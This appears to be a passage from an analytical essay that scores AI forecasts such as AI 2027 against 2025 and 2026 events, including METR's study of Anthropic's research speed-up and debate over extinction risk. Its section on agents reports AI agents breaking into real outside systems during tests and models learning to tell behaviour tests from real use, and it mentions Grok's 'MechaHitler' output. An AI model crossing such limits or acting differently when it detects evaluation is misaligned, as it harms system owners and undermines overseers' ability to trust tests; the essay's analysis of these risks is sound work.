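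Companies have started to report how well AI does the jobs their own staff assign. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Overall, the company's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for running trained models. The overall rate suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

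The gap is wider when horizons are measured at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He concludes that forecasts based on the chart badly overstate what AI can do. He acknowledges some objections, including that employees may assign tasks that turn out to be impossible, whereas METR's tasks are supposed to be possible.

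A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach any given level on real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply, and that the gap roughly tripled. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, and a company could learn very little about its own work from the dates in the table. However, this finding is based on four months of data from one company, and METR's trend also looked different for short periods before it settled.

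## How the forecasts compare with events so far

People who forecast an AI catastrophe have predicted what AI will be able to do, how it will behave, how society will respond and whether humanity will survive. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence about AI's abilities, some disputed evidence about its behaviour and social effects, and none about human survival. *AI 2027* is the easiest of these forecasts to score, because Daniel Kokotajlo and his team included figures and dates.

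### The team's own marks

The AI Futures Project published its first grades for the predictions in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction, it compared actual progress with the progress in the story. A score of 100% meant that events were on schedule, and 50% meant that they were moving half as fast. In the story, for example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model actually reached 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted.

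The team gave its predictions an overall score of about 65%, which it calculated by averaging the scores within each category and then averaging the categories. A plain average of all 15 predictions would have been higher, at 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the team thought mattered less than what AI could do with it.

AI 2027's revenue forecast was close. OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, although its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The forecast was least accurate on how much AI was speeding up software research, where its authors scored progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. That figure is misleading because they had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

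Suppose a gardener thinks a plant is 10 centimetres tall and expects it to reach 16. She later finds that it is 11 centimetres tall, and learns that it was only 4 at the start. The plant has grown 7 centimetres, more than the 6 she predicted. But if she still measures from 10, she will calculate that it grew only 1 centimetre, or 17% of what she predicted.

The team marked most of the story's descriptions as accurate. AI agents did struggle as personal assistants in 2025 while becoming useful to programmers. But the leading American company led the race by at most two months, rather than the three to nine in the story.

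In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase may come from the team no longer counting its old benchmark predictions from mid-2025, such as the poor one for SWE-bench. The team also admitted a clear miss. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and concentrates on catching up, but the team saw no sign of this. Its prediction of a six-month gap between Chinese and American models was nearly right, as the actual gap was about seven months.

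Meanwhile, the team's forecasts had moved later, then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. An important reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

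It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but the size of these changes within five months shows how little the evidence had settled. The assumption the forecasters had lowered in December soon led to their biggest surprise.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how quickly it was improving its models. METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees of Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

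METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. After October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. METR's reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included other companies' models, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

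Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone outside Anthropic who looked only at its released models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, when the Claude Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That explanation is hard to defend given the unreleased models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, though it thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that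 could help other developers move faster.

METR saw more evidence than it could publish, but the unpublished evidence does not necessarily strengthen the case. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Outsiders have more reason to trust the direction of the finding than the figure of 80%.

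According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The public version left out the company's central estimate, which was a speedup of just under 2 times, and its view that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Both were in the private version. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

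The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

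### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates the effect in three steps:

1. AI improves when companies train it with more computing power and when researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double.
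2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of the work. To make discoveries two to three times as fast (Cotra widens the range to allow for uncertainty) without extra chips, the researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for months, the researchers would need a still larger speed-up, perhaps tenfold.

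Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten would achieve less, because its members would have to coordinate and wait for each other.

Anthropic's staff reported about a twelvefold speed-up, close to her figure. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them and her answer is very sensitive to the second step. If discovery depended on researchers' work alone, a threefold gain would need only a threefold speed-up. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated only a twofold speed-up for programmers.

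### "Five months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to compare Anthropic with the company in *AI 2027*. They concluded that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase. AI then adds 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, to the original rate of 1, for a total of about 1.7.

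In the story, AI does not speed up overall progress that much until about five months later, in the spring of 2027. The story gives a higher figure for software research, which AI makes 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026, but software is only part of overall progress. If it accounts for half, overall progress is only 1.45 times as fast.

The team had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from a mathematical model, using each member's own assumptions. Even with Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another prominent forecaster, had predicted only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year.

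When a measurement contradicts a model, either could be wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusted the 4%, and thought a finding like METR's was five times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. She should then have raised her probability that it was real to about 17%, and still thought METR was probably mistaken. The team instead decided that the error was mainly in their model, so they can't have had much trust in its low probabilities. They now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

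Part of their confidence comes from several extrapolations that gave similar dates, from early 2027 to mid-2028, for an AI that could replace the best human researchers. But many of the inputs came from Anthropic during the same few months. If its progress in 2026 turns out to be a temporary burst, several of these methods will fail together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

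### Behind schedule and moving faster

The August grade of 75% and the November finding of "five months ahead" can both be right, because the grade mostly describes how far AI had advanced and the finding mostly describes how fast one company was progressing.

Events can be behind the story's schedule and still be moving faster than the story. At 75% of the story's pace, sixteen months of real time would produce twelve months of the story's progress, leaving events four months behind. If events then moved 1.25 times as fast as the story, they would gain a month every four months and catch up in sixteen months. The higher speed would have to last that whole time, and the evidence for it covers about a year at most.

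The two comparisons also cover different things. The August grade combined revenue, computing power, test scores and public attention across more than one company, while METR studied only Anthropic. The team's earlier figures for AI's contribution to research were educated guesses, made without access to a company's private data. If the team had started from METR's estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same arithmetic would have given a speed-up from AI of about 1.3, which would have surprised them much less.

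The November update is important evidence about AI research at a leading company, but it does not show that the world as a whole is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The Chinese government still hasn't merged its AI projects, and the events that lead to human extinction are years away even on the story's own timetable.

### The mathematics olympiad

A few forecasters gave probabilities long before the result, which makes their record easier to judge. In a 2021 conversation, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement about what would happen before the end of the world. They settled on whether, by 2025, an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

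In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky's forecast did better than Christiano's because he had given this outcome twice the probability. Someone who had thought the two men equally reliable on such questions should afterwards have favoured Yudkowsky by two to one. That is a meaningful shift from one question, but both men had thought the result unlikely, and neither model solved the last and hardest problem. The result is also weak evidence on whether takeoff will be sudden, since very fast but steady improvement in mathematics could have produced the same score.

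In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions about politics and economics, underestimated AI progress more than specialists in AI did. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Across four questions about AI's test scores, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

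The same superforecasters had also given a lower median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, at 0.38% compared with 3% among the specialists. When the institute compared individual participants across all the questions that had been settled, it found no clear relationship between their accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so the superforecasters' errors about AI progress don't show that they were also wrong about the danger.

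### What 421 forecasters expected from 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results of a larger survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. The respondents were already inclined to expect a great deal from AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

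| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
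| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On test scores, the median forecast was close, and it was more often too low than too high. The mathematics result is especially good, given that the best score was only 2% when the survey opened. (A new model raised it to 24% soon afterwards, before some people had answered, so not everyone was predicting from the same starting point.)

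The forecasters were much less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected the companies to earn about half as much revenue as they did, and the public to be more than three times as concerned as it was. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Many of them had thought that AI would struggle to invent new threats, and had overlooked how much it could help a beginner with known ones.

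People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. A forecaster can predict next year's test scores well without knowing how soon human-level machines will arrive, because people disagree about how much the tests measure.

In his 2021 essay on the years up to 2026, Kokotajlo foresaw much of the progress in language models and the rise of AI assistants. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts by 2025, and Meta announced a strong player in 2022. But he later acknowledged that he had expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been.

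Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than his earlier essay. He wrote the essay mostly by extending ordinary trends and did the same for the first two years of *AI 2027*, but the rest of the scenario depends on an intelligence explosion. His success with the essay is therefore a good reason to take those two years seriously, but a weaker reason to trust the rest.

Other forecasts of rapid progress have mixed records too. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* grades a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It rates his sketch of AI revenue as meaningfully behind. He had imagined about $100 billion a year, but the highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. His most dramatic predictions, including AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and a formal American government project to build it, were still unresolved.

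### The sceptics' record

Sceptics' forecasts should be scored too, but they include fewer dates and probabilities. The journalist Ed Zitron, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, kept predicting that AI wouldn't get any better and that the bubble could pop at any moment, according to *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026). The prediction that AI wouldn't improve was wrong. In 2025 alone, the best score on FrontierMath's problems rose from 2% to about 41%.

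The bubble claim is harder to judge because "at any moment" sets no deadline. Rapidly growing revenue suggests that people want the product, but it doesn't show that companies will earn enough to justify their spending. A company can sell something that works and still be worth much less than investors paid for it. Dan Luu's warning about forecasters with one big idea also applies here.

In 2025, El Louadi argued more specifically that attempts at self-improvement gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. METR's study weakens that argument, because AI seems to have been speeding up Anthropic's research for months, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the research from accelerating further over the next year. The study does not completely refute the argument, because people at Anthropic still choose the research and run the company, so nobody has yet shown an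 AI that keeps improving itself without them.

Other sceptics, who said that impressive test scores exaggerate how useful AI is, have been more accurate. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 experiment in which software project maintainers reviewed code that AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, so anyone relying on the benchmark alone would have thought the agents about twice as useful as they were.

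Forecasts of slower progress from careful forecasters are harder to judge. In February 2026, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simple model that predicted AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. That date now seems late to many of his colleagues, but it is too early to call it wrong. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research, an organisation that works on the danger of AI taking over, argued that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. That deadline is still a few months away.

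### Agents that broke into real systems

Forecasters have also predicted how AI will behave, and this part of the forecasts is no longer fiction. The clearest evidence is from 2026, when AI agents broke into real outside computer systems during tests.

People who fear a catastrophe see the break-ins as an early example of what they predicted. If weaker systems already cross limits that people meant to set, more capable ones may do it in ways that people can't detect or undo.

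Others see the incidents as engineering failures, as Melanie Mitchell did in the OpenAI case. On this reading, the incidents are a reason to build better test environments.

Both descriptions fit the facts, so the incidents are only moderate evidence for catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will escape human control, and that break-ins like these were twice as likely by now if it will escape (90%) as if it won't (45%). She should raise her estimate to about 18%, or less if she thinks careless testing would probably have produced such incidents anyway. Cotra considers METR's study much stronger evidence about AI risk than the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

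The incidents are stronger evidence about whether tests can reassure us. In November 2026, researchers writing for METR reported that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of good behaviour from tests of ability, often because something about the surroundings looked fake. If a model can recognise a test of its behaviour, good results are weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere. The METR finding is what one would expect if Nate Soares was right that good behaviour now is weak evidence about later systems, and the people who build the tests can't easily rule that out. The finding does not mean that the models are hiding a plan.

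*AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened users or told them to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The *AI 2027* team listed this as a possible counterexample but wasn't sure it counted, because users had partly provoked it.

### Whether a good record earns belief about extinction

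In November 2026, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argued that the forecasting record is a reason for alarm. He asked readers to imagine one group of experts who sound reasonable but have been wrong about AI for over a decade, and another whose claims sound insane but have repeatedly been right. He had once agreed with the first group and thought that young people who studied the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent. The second group now expects a catastrophe, and he thinks people should listen.

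This argument is partly right. If people have repeatedly dismissed a group's predictions as absurd and the predictions have come true, sounding absurd is a poor reason to dismiss the next one. A good record should also lead people to consider the group's reasons carefully, particularly when some of those reasons led it to predict the progress.

But Bregman's two groups, the alarmed forecasters and the people who thought ChatGPT was a hoax, leave out many people. Gary Marcus expects superintelligence eventually but doubts that it would kill everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, so they don't consider it a hoax either. To show that alarm is justified, one would have to compare the alarmed forecasters with these critics instead.

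The alarmed forecasters have also been wrong more often than Bregman suggests. The *AI 2027* team expected faster progress on programming tests and a more dramatic response from China than occurred. They then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up behind his claim that the world is five months ahead of "their scariest predictions". That underestimate was also an error, though perhaps a more frightening one than an overestimate, so it is odd to count it as proof of good judgement.

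The argument is weakest in moving from AI's abilities to human extinction. Suppose someone had given each of the four claims behind the forecast a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, and so arrived at about 13%. If the record on capabilities persuades her to raise the first claim, about AI's abilities, to 95%, her total rises to about 21%. For a disaster of this size, that is a large increase, and it would justify a good deal of effort at prevention. But most of her remaining doubt concerns whether AI will have harmful goals, whether people could correct it and whether losing control would be fatal. Correct predictions about mathematics and programming provide little evidence on those points.

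The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants whose predictions had been more accurate were not noticeably more worried about extinction. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected human-level machines soon predicted no better than those who expected them later. These studies cover only a few years and a limited set of questions, so a relationship between accuracy and these views could still appear. For now, deferring to the best forecasters does not settle how great the danger is, because they disagree about it.

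Some readers accept Bregman's premise but object to his remedy. In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Foster (2026) finds it ludicrous to tell people that AI may kill them within five years and then ask them to call their representatives, protest and donate. His objection is about how people should act if the forecast is right, so it doesn't bear on the forecast's accuracy.

Nobody has tested a forecast of human extinction, but some new forecasts are easier to check because they include disasters that many people would survive. In November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally within a year (Wennerberg 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Shlegeris included death and enslavement, but also the release of biological weapons and the outbreak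 of major wars. The same month, Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, spoke of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

If life is still normal in November 2027, that will not prove Shlegeris wrong, because he thought this more likely than not. Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to begin replacing the best human researchers during 2027, and readers will know by that November whether it has. If it has not, that would count more heavily against their forecast, because they gave it a better than even chance.
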